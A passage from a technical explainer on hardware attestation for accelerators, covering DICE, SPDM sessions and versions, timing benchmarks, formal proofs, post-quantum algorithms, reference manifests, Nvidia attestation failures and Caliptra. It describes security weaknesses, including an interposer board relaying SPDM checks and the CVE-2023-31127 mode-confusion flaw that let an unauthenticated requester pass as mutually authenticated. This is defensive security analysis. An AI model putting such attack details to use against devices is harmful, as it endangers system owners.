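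### Where DICE fits

SPDM requires the device to sign with the private key that belongs to the last certificate in the chosen chain. The DMTF lets the maker decide how the device obtains that key, but strongly recommends a unique key for each device, generated from a strong random seed.

In the DMTF's device certificate model, the simplest arrangement, the last certificate contains a fixed key that identifies the device. DICE suits the alias certificate model, in which the identity key certifies further keys, such as DICE's alias keys. A device can also work without certificates if someone gave the requester the device's public key beforehand in a trusted environment.

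In the DICE example with three layers, the `CERTIFICATE` reply would contain the maker's certificates, the certificate for identity key A and the certificates for alias keys B and C. Key C would sign the challenge and the measurements. After the one-byte change to layer 1, the accelerator would sign with key E instead. The hash of its certificate chain would also change, so a driver with a stored copy would notice the difference in the reply to `GET_DIGESTS`. Some signature algorithms add random data, which may change the hash whenever the device regenerates its certificates, so a different hash alone doesn't prove that the firmware was altered.

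With DICE, the driver learns about the firmware from two sources. The firmware that answers SPDM requests supplies the measurement blocks, and the layer below it supplies the hashes in the DICE certificates. If someone alters the firmware that answers requests, that firmware can put false hashes in the measurement blocks and sign them with its own alias key. But it can't change the certificate for that key, which contains the altered firmware's true hash. A verifier should therefore read the certificates as well as the blocks. On a device with a single fixed key, the certificates don't provide this check.

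### Who can ask

SPDM messages can travel over several kinds of connection, and anyone who wants to question an accelerator needs access to one of them.

The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) connects the parts of a server that monitor and control its hardware. It can run over a two-wire bus or over PCI Express, the fast connection between a server's processor and its accelerators. The usual requester on MCTP is the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that administrators can reach even when the main processor is off. In a rented server, this controller normally belongs to the cloud provider.

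Data Object Exchange (DOE) is a mailbox in a PCI Express device's configuration registers. Software on the main processor, including the server's boot firmware and operating system, can use it to send SPDM messages. SPDM messages can also travel over TCP, the internet's basic transport protocol, and since May 2025 over the commands that storage drives use.

The projects that use or plan to use *libspdm*, DMTF's open-source library for requesters and responders, suggest which software sends SPDM requests in practice. Nvidia can build the library into its open Linux driver for GPUs. EDK II, a widely used base for boot firmware, and Arm's software for managing protected virtual machines both include it. OpenBMC, an open-source system for management controllers, plans to add it.

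A remote customer usually can't reach these connections, so a program on the server must query the device for the customer. The customer can supply the nonce, and the program must return the negotiation messages and measurement requests along with the answer, because the customer needs the full transcript to check the signature. A malicious program can withhold the answer but can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

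Boot firmware can use SPDM to check devices before the operating system starts. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) presents firmware that checks every PCI Express and USB device during start-up. If a device fails, the firmware continues to boot without using it. The devices also authenticate the firmware. In tests on an emulated computer, the checks made the firmware run 13% more instructions on average and use 8% more processor cycles.

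### Versions 1.0 to 1.4

The table combines the dates in the specification's change log with the summary in DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025). The log's date for version 1.0 is about two months before publication.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | October 2019 | Authentication of devices and measurements |
| 1.1 | July 2020 | Encrypted sessions, and authentication of the requester by the device |
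| 1.2 | November 2021 | Alias certificates, installation of certificates, splitting of large messages, and the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 |
| 1.3 | April 2023 | Several keys per algorithm, notification of events, event logs and a standard way to label manifests |
| 1.4 | May 2025 | Post-quantum algorithms, and separate banks of certificate slots for different signature algorithms |

Before version 1.4, a device with more than one signature algorithm could have eight slots for each, but a requester could manage only the slots for the algorithm it had just negotiated. The banks in version 1.4 remove this restriction.

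Software can lag behind the specification. The DMTF's own library supports the post-quantum algorithms but still lacks the new messages from version 1.4 and some from version 1.3. A product advertised as supporting SPDM 1.4 may therefore implement only part of that version.

SPDM became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706, in February 2026. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) combines four documents written by the DMTF: the core specification, the rules for sending its messages over MCTP, and two specifications for encrypted messages. The joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology adopted the text through a procedure for specifications that other organisations have already published.

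The international standard, ISO/IEC 25706, gives governments and companies a stable text to cite in contracts. But it contains version 1.3.1 of the core protocol, so a contract that cites only the standard doesn't require the additions in version 1.4. The standard also omits the DMTF's rules for TCP and storage drives.

### How long the exchange takes

Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, timed each message on an emulated device, a simple random number generator. The requester was a Linux driver, and both sides used libspdm with SPDM 1.1. The host was a desktop computer with an Intel i7-10700KF processor running at 3.8 gigahertz. The device held five measurements of 128 bytes each, and the researchers ran every step 100 times. These are the average processor times for the slowest steps:

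| Step | Requester | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching and checking certificates | 17.4 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Challenge | About 8 ms | About 3.5 ms |
| All measurements in one request | 7.9 ms | 3.5 ms |
| Measurements one by one, with one signature | 9.0 ms | 3.6 ms |
| Key exchange for an encrypted session | 13.5 ms | 10.1 ms |

Creating and checking signatures takes most of the time. Certificates take the requester the longest because it has to check several signatures, while the device only sends stored data. Each of the other messages took the requester less than a millisecond.

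Alves and colleagues put a typical start-up exchange, including the key exchange, at about 50 milliseconds. In a second experiment with an emulated hard drive, Linux took 66 milliseconds longer to boot with SPDM (3.55 seconds, up from 3.48). That difference could easily be chance, because they measured only 15 boots and the times had a standard deviation of about a second, but it agrees with the timings of the individual messages.

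A real accelerator may take longer than these figures suggest, because it may sign with a small security processor, while the emulated device ran on a fast desktop processor. Even if each signature took ten times as long, the check would add well under a second before a job that runs for hours.

Encrypting all data adds much more overhead than checking a device once. Encrypting the traffic to the emulated drive cut its sequential read speed in one test from 2.0 gigabytes per second to 28 megabytes per second. The researchers found no significant difference with mixed random reads and writes, because the physical disk was already the slowest part.

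## Are SPDM's encrypted sessions secure?

A signed SPDM response proves that a genuine accelerator took part in the exchange, but not that later data will go only to that accelerator. An attacker can insert a board between a server and its accelerator that passes the driver's checks by forwarding each request and returning the accelerator's replies. When the driver then sends a confidential model over the same connection, the board can copy it or divert it to another chip.

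An SPDM session prevents this by giving the driver and the accelerator shared encryption keys. The accelerator signs the messages used to create the keys, so the driver can verify that it shares them with the device it has just authenticated.

### Setting up a session

The two sides usually agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each side generates a temporary key pair and sends the other its public half. Each then combines its own private half with the other's public half, which gives both the same secret. Someone who sees only the two public halves can't compute it.

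*Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) sets out the exchange for devices with certificates:

1. The driver sends `KEY_EXCHANGE`, which contains its public half, a nonce and its part of a session number.
2. The accelerator replies with its own public half, its own nonce and its part of the session number. It signs the transcript with the private key from its certificate, and adds an HMAC of the transcript under a key derived from the new secret.
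3. The driver checks both and sends `FINISH` with an HMAC of its own.
4. The accelerator checks that HMAC and confirms. Both sides then switch to the keys for ordinary data.

The signature in step 2 covers both public halves. If the attacker's board forwards them unchanged, it can't compute the secret, so it can't read the later traffic. If it substitutes its own public half, the signature check fails.

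Both sides derive their keys in stages:

```
handshake secret = HMAC( zeros, shared secret )
handshake key    = HKDF( handshake secret, role, transcript )
```

HKDF is a standard key derivation function built from HMAC. The role is "requester" or "responder", so each direction has its own key. Further HKDF steps produce the data keys. Either side can replace its key during the session by deriving a new one from the old. The derivation can't be reversed, so an attacker who steals the current key can't recover earlier ones.

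### Pre-shared keys and mutual authentication

Two devices can instead use a symmetric key installed in both beforehand. They exchange nonces and derive the session keys from this pre-shared key, without certificates, signatures or Diffie-Hellman. This suits devices too simple for public-key cryptography. According to Intel's *Device Attestation Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2023), the responding device can return a summary of its measurements in the same exchange, protected by an HMAC.

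But someone has to install the pre-shared key at both ends without leaking it, and anyone who steals it later can decrypt recorded sessions, because the nonces were sent unencrypted. Since both ends hold the same key, either could have produced a given HMAC, so a remote customer can't treat it as independent evidence from the device.

A pre-shared key authenticates both sides, because only the two partners should be able to derive the session keys. With certificates, the session normally authenticates only the accelerator, and the requester could be anyone. One-way authentication is enough for a customer who wants to send data to a genuine GPU, but a device that accepts firmware updates or releases stored data through the session also needs to authenticate the requester. It can set a flag in its reply to require mutual authentication, and the requester must then sign the transcript in `FINISH`.

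Devices with pre-shared public keys instead of certificates run the same exchange as with certificates, but check the signatures against the stored keys.

### Link encryption and protected virtual machines

SPDM sessions suit short messages. An accelerator exchanges far more data with its server, and does so faster than software could easily encrypt it. PCI Express therefore has its own hardware encryption at each end of the link, called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). Yao, Matusiewicz and Zimmer (2022), in *Post Quantum Design in SPDM for Device Authentication and Key Establishment*, list IDE's key management among the protocols built on SPDM. The host authenticates the accelerator, opens an SPDM session and uses it to deliver the IDE keys.

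The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), another protocol on their list, handles assigning a device, or part of one, to a protected virtual machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the cloud provider's software.

Intel's paper describes two security managers, one on the host and one inside the accelerator. The virtual machine trusts the host's manager, which authenticates the accelerator against a list of acceptable roots. It then opens a secure channel to the accelerator's manager and uses that channel to read the device's details and manage the assigned interface. The cloud provider's software may add roots to the list. Intel treats these additions as untrusted and has the host record them in the virtual machine's own measurements, where a remote verifier can see them.

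Because the link keys and the assignment messages depend on the SPDM session, a flaw in the session could expose both.

### What the first formal analysis proved

When Cremers and colleagues began their work on SPDM, the only published analysis of its security was a three-page section in a DMTF white paper. SPDM borrows much from TLS 1.3, which researchers had studied closely, but proofs about TLS don't carry over because SPDM's rules for message order are different and more complex.

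The researchers used Tamarin, a program that takes descriptions of a protocol, an attacker and a security property. It searches for a proof that the property always holds or an attack that violates it, though the search may never finish. The attacker controls the network and can read, alter, drop or insert any message. In some of the models, the attacker can also obtain a valid certificate that lists an honest device's name with the attacker's key. Tamarin treats the cryptography itself as unbreakable.

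SPDM 1.2 was too large for the tool to handle at once, so Cremers and colleagues split it into four models:

| Model | Properties proved |
|---|---|
| Attestation before a session | Authentication of the device and of its signed measurements |
| Session with certificates | Authentication of the device, mutual authentication, secrecy of the handshake secret |
| Session with pre-shared public keys | Mutual authentication, secrecy of the handshake secret |
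| Session with a pre-shared symmetric key | Mutual authentication, secrecy of the handshake secret |

They also proved that key updates protect earlier traffic, but only in a restricted model where each party could take each step once per session.

The DMTF recommends a challenge before measurement, but the researchers' measurement proof held without one against the attackers they modelled.

They also listed weaknesses in the design that the proofs don't exclude. Each side contributes only two bytes to the session number. With a pre-shared key, the device may leave out its nonce, and protection against replayed messages then depends on that short number. SPDM also lets makers define their own messages with few restrictions, and a badly designed message that reuses the protocol's secrets could break its security guarantees. SPDM authenticates keys, but the protocol itself doesn't tie a key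 to a particular piece of hardware.

The analysis left out messages defined by individual manufacturers, and it didn't examine in detail whether an attacker could force the two sides to use weak algorithms. It also used four separate models, which couldn't reveal an attack that combines messages from two modes. In 2023, the researchers thought no existing method could handle a complete model.

### The flaw between two modes

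A year later, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024) combined every mode into a single model in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*. It has 71 rules, compared with 41 in the largest of the four earlier models. They expected the combination to be secure but hard to prove secure. Using Tamarin, they instead found that an attacker with no keys could open a session that the device would treat as mutually authenticated.

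In certificate mode, anyone can start a session and derive fresh keys with the device, because the requester doesn't have to identify itself until the end. In pre-shared key mode, the requester proves its identity by having the session keys. The device stored session keys from both modes in the same place and didn't check which mode had produced them, so it could accept keys from an anonymous exchange as proof that the requester held the pre-shared key.

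The researchers confirmed the attack on the DMTF's libspdm library and reported it. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2023-31127. OSV's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023) rates its severity at 9.0 out of 10, which counts as critical. CVELogic's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023) also lists a score of 8.8. The 9.0 is for an attacker on a neighbouring network and damage that spreads beyond the device, while the 8.8 is for an attacker anywhere on the network and damage confined to the device.

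The flaw applies under narrower conditions than its scores suggest. According to NIST's *CVE-2023-31127 Detail*, it affects only devices that support both modes and require mutual authentication. A genuine device with the flaw might obey an attacker posing as its authorised controller. Requesters aren't affected, so a fake accelerator couldn't use the flaw to pass a driver's checks.

Sources also differ on the affected versions. The NIST entry lists libspdm versions before 2.3.1 as affected, but Cremers and colleagues demonstrated the flaw on 2.3.1 itself. The NIST entry also mentions a patch in 2.3.2, and CVELogic lists every version before 2.3.2 as affected. It is safest to assume that 2.3.2 is the first repaired release.

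### Specification or code?

According to the NIST entry, "The SPDM specification (DSP0274) does not contain this vulnerability." By this account, libspdm should have detected that the session's hashes didn't match, but failed to. But Cremers and colleagues checked the text of SPDM 1.2.1 and concluded that it allows the attack. The text describes each message and the conditions for sending it, but doesn't explicitly lay out the permitted sequences of messages, so the researchers had to reconstruct them.

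Both sides may be describing the same gap. The specification presents the two modes as separate procedures, and a careful programmer might never have let one mode finish a session that the other began. But the specification didn't tell programmers to check for this. The DMTF added that check in version 1.3, which supports the researchers' view that the specification needed fixing as well as the code.

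The specification itself left room for the mistake, so a team working from version 1.2 could have made it without using libspdm. Cremers and colleagues found only one other accessible implementation with pre-shared keys, written in Rust, and it had the same flaw. Buyers should therefore ask whether a device's firmware enforces the mode check, as well as which version of libspdm it uses, if any.

### The repair and its proof

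The repaired device records how each session began and rejects a finishing message from the other mode. In libspdm this took little new code, because the library already had a flag for whether a session used a pre-shared symmetric key. The researchers would prefer devices to record the exact mode, because the flag doesn't distinguish certificates from pre-shared public keys.

They then added the check to their model and ran Tamarin again. It proved device authentication, measurement integrity and, in every mode, both mutual authentication and secrecy of the handshake secret. The work on the model took three to four months, and the main proofs took less than three hours of computing.

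This is strong evidence about the protocol's logic in version 1.2. It doesn't rule out programming errors in libspdm or in a chip maker's own code, and it doesn't cover the features that versions 1.3 and 1.4 added. The result also depended on the researchers modelling each message as a separate step that the device may or may not accept. If they had written each mode as one fixed sequence, as is natural in some other tools, they would have missed the flaw.

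Several of the weaknesses from 2023 remained. The researchers were also concerned that some devices save memory by keeping a partner's certificates between connections, and check that they are valid only when storing them. A device might then accept a certificate that has expired since it was stored.

### Post-quantum algorithms in SPDM 1.4

The proofs assume that nobody can break the underlying cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman and ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. SPDM 1.4 therefore supports three algorithms that NIST, the US standards institute, chose for their resistance to such computers: ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures, and ML-KEM to replace Diffie-Hellman. The hashes and HMACs in DICE don't need replacing, though they may need longer outputs.

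With ML-KEM, the driver sends a temporary public key. The accelerator uses it to encrypt a fresh secret and returns the result, which only the driver can decrypt. The DMTF kept the rest of the exchange, so the accelerator still signs the transcript and both sides still derive their keys in stages.

The new algorithms need much more space. NIST's standards fix the sizes, in bytes. P-384 is an elliptic curve with 384-bit keys:

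| Algorithm | Purpose | Public key | Signature or reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | Signature | 96 | 96 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Signature | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Signature | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-192s | Signature | 48 | 16,224 |
| Diffie-Hellman on P-384 | Key exchange | 96 | 96 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Key exchange | 1,568 | 1,568 |

Yao and colleagues pair P-384 with algorithms at NIST's security level 3, which includes ML-DSA-65. An ML-DSA-65 signature is about 34 times as long as an ECDSA one.

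Certificate chains grow by even more bytes, because each certificate contains both a key and a signature. In a chain of four certificates, the keys and signatures take up 768 bytes with P-384 and 28,876 bytes with ML-DSA-87. A device that sends 2,048 bytes at a time would need at least 15 messages for the longer chain. That chain easily fits in a GPU's main memory, but the security processor that answers SPDM requests may have little memory of its own.

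DICE makes the move to post-quantum algorithms harder. Yao and colleagues point out that every DICE layer has to support the new algorithm before the device can issue post-quantum alias certificates. The code that derives the identity key is often permanent, and if it supports only ECDSA, a firmware update can't give the chip a post-quantum identity key derived in the same way.

Before the two sides agree on an algorithm, a device announces how long its cryptography takes. A device that supports both older and post-quantum algorithms therefore has to announce the slower time. Yao and colleagues proposed a separate time limit for post-quantum algorithms.

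They also designed a hybrid mode, in which a device uses an old and a new algorithm together and an attacker has to break both. SPDM 1.4 has no hybrid mode, because the two sides can agree on only one algorithm for each purpose. A verifier could still question a device twice, once with ECDSA and once with ML-DSA, and require both signatures to be valid. That would help with attestation but wouldn't combine two key exchanges in one session. Outside SPDM, the open-source root of trust Caliptra already checks two kinds of signature on its own firmware.

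### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, citing discoveries by AI companies. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the advice came shortly before a 1 January deadline under CNSA 2.0, the agency's list of approved algorithms.

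Three days later, Anthropic (2026) wrote in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the findings "do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards" and pose no immediate threat to the public. ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are all NIST standards, so the assurance covers the algorithms SPDM 1.4 added. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms.

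Anthropic had separately published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the joint statement describes these results as unrelated. They include a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. The computation it needs grows much more slowly with key size than cryptographers expected, so larger keys would add less protection than they had assumed. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, finds that attacking the current standards with the algorithm would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the algorithm doesn't break lattice-based cryptography.

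CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards at the highest security level each application can support, which is a reason to choose ML-DSA-87 for signatures. It also encourages hybrids and systems whose algorithms are easy to replace. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions instead of lattices, so it gives SPDM devices an alternative if lattice attacks improve, but its signatures are much longer.

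The security of ECDSA P-384 is less clear. Tsai (2026) quotes two early reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told readers to assume the problem affects anything using RSA (an older public-key algorithm) or elliptic curves. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the advisory that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected, while P-384 "might" serve as a stopgap.

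If someone broke P-384, they could calculate a device's private key from its public certificate and sign false measurements. Factory certificates usually have no expiry date, so verifiers would have to stop accepting them, and the devices would need new keys.

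## How does a verifier decide whether a measurement is acceptable?

A verifier judges a measurement by comparing it with a reference value. Vendors publish reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs). Comparing the two hashes is trivial, and most of the effort goes into making sure that the measurement comes from a genuine device and that the reference value comes from someone entitled to set it.

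### The checks in order

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists about thirty results that the company's verifier reports for each GPU. They come from checks that suit almost any SPDM device, and a verifier would normally run them in this order:

1. Check the signatures in the device's certificate chain, up to a root certificate that the verifier already trusts. Reject expired certificates.
2. Ask the issuers whether they have revoked any certificate in the chain.
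3. Check the signature on the measurements and the nonce that the device signed with them. If the device uses DICE, also check that the firmware hash in its certificate matches the one in its report.
4. Find the manifest for the firmware version that the device reports.
5. Check the manifest's own signature, certificates and revocation status.
6. Compare the measurements with the reference values one by one.
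7. Apply a policy to the results.

The version in step 4 comes from the device, but a false version doesn't help an attacker. If altered firmware reports its version as 1.1, the verifier fetches the manifest for 1.1 and finds that the hashes differ. However, this comparison doesn't catch unaltered firmware with a known flaw. If release 1.0 has such a flaw and a device running it reports its version correctly, the verifier fetches the manifest for 1.0 and every value matches.

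An Nvidia GPU needs two manifests, one for the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the board) and one for the firmware that the driver loads at start-up. Each manifest marks its own measurements as active, and the verifier reports a conflict if both mark the same measurement as active.

Appraisal also fails if the manifest is missing, regardless of the GPU's condition. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a 2025 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a prospective buyer of an H200 GPU cited a report that Nvidia's manifest service had no file for one VBIOS version. A manifest for what looked like a newer version had since appeared.

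Whoever relies on the result sets the policy in step 7. The policy might require the latest release, forbid debugging or set a minimum security version. A device can pass every comparison and still fail the policy. *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100* includes a user's log in which Nvidia's software found that all the measurements matched but rejected the result because one item conflicted with the user's policy. The outcome often determines whether a program receives its secrets. In one set-up Nvidia describes, software gets the keys to encrypted program images only after the verifier has approved the evidence.

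### Revocation

Device certificates often have no expiry date, so revocation is the main way to withdraw trust in them. Verifiers usually check for revocation with the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier sends the certificate's serial number to a server that responds on the issuer's behalf, and the server returns a signed status of good, revoked or unknown.

The example answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for one day. A verifier could store such an answer and use it offline, but might then miss a revocation for up to a day. An attacker who controls the connection could also replay an old "good" answer. Nvidia's verifier therefore checks that the answer contains the nonce from its own request.

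The user's next step depends on which certificate the issuer has revoked. For a revoked device certificate, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises getting a replacement. If the certificate belongs to a manifest, the driver or VBIOS is "no longer usable" and the user must switch to another version. Nvidia can therefore withdraw a firmware release from every GPU at once without changing anything on the GPUs.

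Issuers can also put a certificate on hold, which revokes it temporarily. Nvidia's verifier adds a warning in that case, so a policy can treat a hold differently from a permanent revocation. Manifest certificates can also expire, and Nvidia tells users to update when that happens. An old release may therefore fail because of its age, even if nobody has tampered with it or found a flaw.

### SWID manifests and CoRIM

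The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* sets out what a manifest must contain, whatever its file format. The manifest must list the reference measurements and identify its issuer, the organisation that produced them, and the component they describe. It must also have integrity protection.

SWID (software identification) tags are an XML format for describing software. Nvidia uses them for the driver and VBIOS manifests of its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, according to its *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*. Each manifest gives the product and version, followed by numbered entries. An entry contains a hash, a flag showing whether the entry is active, and the number of alternative values. The manifest ends with a signature and the certificates needed to check it.

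The Trusted Computing Group's rules for using SWID with individual components date from October 2025. They include extensions for SPDM, according to NSA Cybersecurity. In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group listed a matching specification for CoRIM, the other main format.

CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) is a compact binary format from the IETF. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a container for one or more tags. The tag for hardware and firmware, called a CoMID, links a part of a device to the measurements it should produce.

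A CoRIM can specify conditions other than an exact match. For example, it can set a minimum security version, so that one entry also accepts later releases. Several organisations can sign the same file, and the suppliers of different components can each provide their own values.

The draft also describes how a verifier should process a CoRIM. The verifier keeps a list of claims and records who supports each one. When a measurement enters the list, the device is its only supporter. If a reference value matches the measurement, the verifier adds the manufacturer as a second supporter. A measurement without a match stays on the list with only the device's support, and the policy determines whether that is acceptable.

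A vendor can adapt CoRIM to its products by writing a profile, a public document that specifies which optional parts and extensions it uses. A verifier that doesn't recognise a file's profile must reject the whole file. This prevents misreadings, but a verifier that handles devices from many vendors has to support many profiles.

CoRIM isn't finished. The working group began its final review in October 2025, and version 12 of Birkholz and colleagues' draft, dated 1 November 2026, was still in that review. Michael Richardson, who guides the draft through the IETF process, wrote in August 2025 that the format was needed and well designed but "quite complex/tedious". He thought it would benefit from another implementation, because nearly everyone behind the existing ones had also helped write the draft. Microsoft Azure has since published one, *corim*, which follows version 10.

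Vendors that adopted CoRIM early have files in older versions of the format. Nvidia's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* says the company's networking products follow version 6. When contributors to an IETF wiki examined one of these files in April 2025, they had to remove two outer labels, which version 7 had dropped, before converting it to readable text.

### A worked example

Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* explains what each measurement from the ConnectX-9 network adapter means and shows which ones the CoRIM includes. The table below uses three of these measurements, with invented values and hashes shortened to four characters. In this example, someone has altered the adapter's network firmware without changing its version number.

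| Index | Contents | Device reports | Manifest lists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Version of the network firmware, 3 bytes | 1042 | 1042 | Match |
| 11 | SHA-512 hash of the network firmware, 64 bytes | 90fa… | 5d02… | Mismatch |
| 12 | SHA-512 hash of the hardware configuration, 64 bytes | 3be7… | Nothing | No comparison |

Index 8 matches because a version number is only a label, and the attacker didn't change it. The change shows up in index 11, so a verifier that checked only version numbers would have accepted the adapter.

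If the altered firmware also answered SPDM requests, it could report 5d02… at index 11. Indices 15 and 16 help the verifier catch this because they repeat the firmware hashes from two of the adapter's DICE certificates, and the manifest lists the correct value for both. The verifier can compare the certificates directly with the manifest, and as the earlier DICE example showed, firmware can't change the hash that the layer below has certified.

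The adapter uses 20 indices, and the manifest leaves out four of them, including index 12, so the verifier can't judge that measurement. Index 50, another of the four, includes the adapter's own identifier and a nonce, so no shared manifest could list its value. The same reasoning probably applies to index 13, a hash of the "instance-based" hardware configuration. An owner could record the values at indices 12 and 13 on installation and check later that they haven't changed. That would detect tampering in the data centre but not in the supply chain.

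Index 18, also absent from the manifest, contains minimum security versions for three pieces of firmware. These appear to be the oldest releases the adapter will still accept. A customer worried about downgrades would have to read this value and set a limit for it.

The manifest covers index 14, which shows whether anyone has unlocked the adapter for debugging or customer support. The reference value has every bit set to zero, so an unlocked adapter fails the comparison even if all its firmware is genuine.

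### What remains vendor-specific

SPDM standardises the messages that carry these measurements, and CoRIM standardises the file that lists their expected values, but only Nvidia's documentation explains what index 11 means. The meaning of an index can also change between versions of the same product's table. Index 18 in the ConnectX-9 table was reserved in version 1.2.0 and gained its present meaning in 1.3.0.

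SPDM defines some common labels, but vendors don't always use them. It has a type code for security version numbers, but the ConnectX-9 labels its security version number as general firmware configuration. SPDM also reserves index 254 for the device's mode, including debugging, while Nvidia's table puts debug status at index 14 in a private format. A general-purpose verifier that looked only for the standard labels would miss both the version number and the debug status.

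The certificates can differ too. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that BlueField-3, another Nvidia network chip, follows an early DICE draft. The chip stores a plain firmware hash in a certificate field that the Trusted Computing Group has reserved for the fuller TcbInfo description.

The IETF wiki describes similar gaps in a manifest for the ConnectX-7, an older adapter. Its five measurements had numbers but no descriptions. The manifest had no profile, and its entries didn't identify the product, so a verifier had to infer the product from the identifiers of the CoRIM and the CoMID inside it. Nvidia builds the CoMID's identifier from the device's PCI Express identifiers and the firmware version, as in "15b3102115b3003300-28.39.4082".

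Nvidia's GPU manifests reveal even less, with entry names such as "Measurement_0". A verifier can still compare two hashes without knowing what they describe, but if the comparison fails, the customer can't tell which part of the device has changed.

### When a legitimate repair fails the check

Some Hopper GPUs failed attestation because of a repair method that Nvidia designed. Nvidia explains in its advisory that diagnostic software can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, which are tiny one-time switches on the chip. The GPU then works normally and doesn't have to be returned, but its measurements change. Drivers older than 550.127.05 don't recognise the new values as valid, so the verifier reports a mismatch.

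The advisory lists the five affected driver releases by the names of their manifests. This suggests that Nvidia fixed the problem by adding the repaired configuration to the reference values for later drivers.

The mismatch was accurate, since the hardware had changed, but a verifier can't tell from a hash whether a change is a repair or an attack. Nvidia suggests showing the advisory to security teams to confirm that the failure is harmless. The advisory is weak evidence by itself, because tampering could cause the same error on a GPU with an affected driver. Updating the driver and attesting again is a better test. A repaired GPU should then pass, while most tampering should still cause a mismatch.

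A failure on Google's cloud is harder to interpret. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot on GCP* (GitHub user lripoll96, 2026) describes a virtual machine with an H100, a Hopper GPU, that passed attestation after a fresh start but failed after a reboot. Only the comparison at index 9 failed. It failed with the same expected hash and the same reported hash on 19 February and 2 March, which suggests a repeatable cause rather than random corruption. The user asked what index 9 measures and whether Nvidia documents the indices.

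Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the fault as a known issue and says that Google and Nvidia are working on a fix. Until the fix is ready, it recommends fully stopping and restarting the machine. The workaround may be safe, but customers who restart after every mismatch could overlook a real attack. Nvidia's general advice is to reset the device, reload the driver and try once more, then stop using the device if it still fails.

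### Genuine, unmodified and free of known flaws

A successful attestation can support three different conclusions about a device, and each needs its own checks:

| Conclusion | Checks that support it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The device is genuine | Certificates, revocation, signature and nonce | Someone may have altered the firmware |
| The firmware is unmodified | Comparison with a signed manifest | The release may have known flaws |
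| The firmware has no known flaws | Comparison of its version with security bulletins | Nobody may have found the flaws yet |

"Unmodified" applies only to what the device measures. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, a user altered the GPU's kernel driver, which runs on the server's main processor, and the GPU still passed. According to a reply, the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver. To check the driver, the customer needs separate attestation of the virtual machine it runs in.

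Unmodified software can also have security flaws. Underhill (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms*, reports that in January 2026 Nvidia patched several high-severity flaws in its GPU drivers, some of which could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. The flawed drivers were genuine Nvidia releases, so a matching measurement would not have revealed the flaws.

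Google Cloud describes GPU attestation as a way to identify the software version, which the customer can then check for vulnerabilities. CoRIM could automate part of that check. Its reference values can describe undesired states as well as desired ones, and its endorsements can attach facts, such as test results, to a device whose measurements match. A vendor or independent laboratory could use these features to mark a release as unsafe. Nvidia can already revoke the manifest of a flawed GPU release, but until it does, customers have to exclude that release through their own policies.

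## What does the open-source root of trust Caliptra add?

Caliptra is a small root of trust that a company can build into its own chip. It has its own processor, cryptographic circuits and protected key store, and it runs DICE for itself and for the rest of the chip. Its developers publish the circuit design, boot ROM and firmware under an open-source licence. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began the project, and Microsoft's Russinovich announced it at the Open Compute Project's 2022 summit. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware organisation within the Linux Foundation, now hosts the code. The project's home page, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, lists data-centre CPUs, GPUs and similar large chips as the targets.

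Caliptra occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre in a modern manufacturing process, according to its version 2.0 specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). At 400 megahertz, it boots and produces its DICE keys and certificates in under 200 milliseconds, then mostly waits for requests. The larger version, which also handles secure boot and recovery, has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key storage, according to Bryankel's Microsoft article *Caliptra 2.1* (2025).

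### Why share code as well as a specification?

DICE specifies what chip designers should build, but each maker decides how to hide the UDS, how to compute the CDI and whether the engine can be updated. A buyer can't see how well the maker carried out those decisions.

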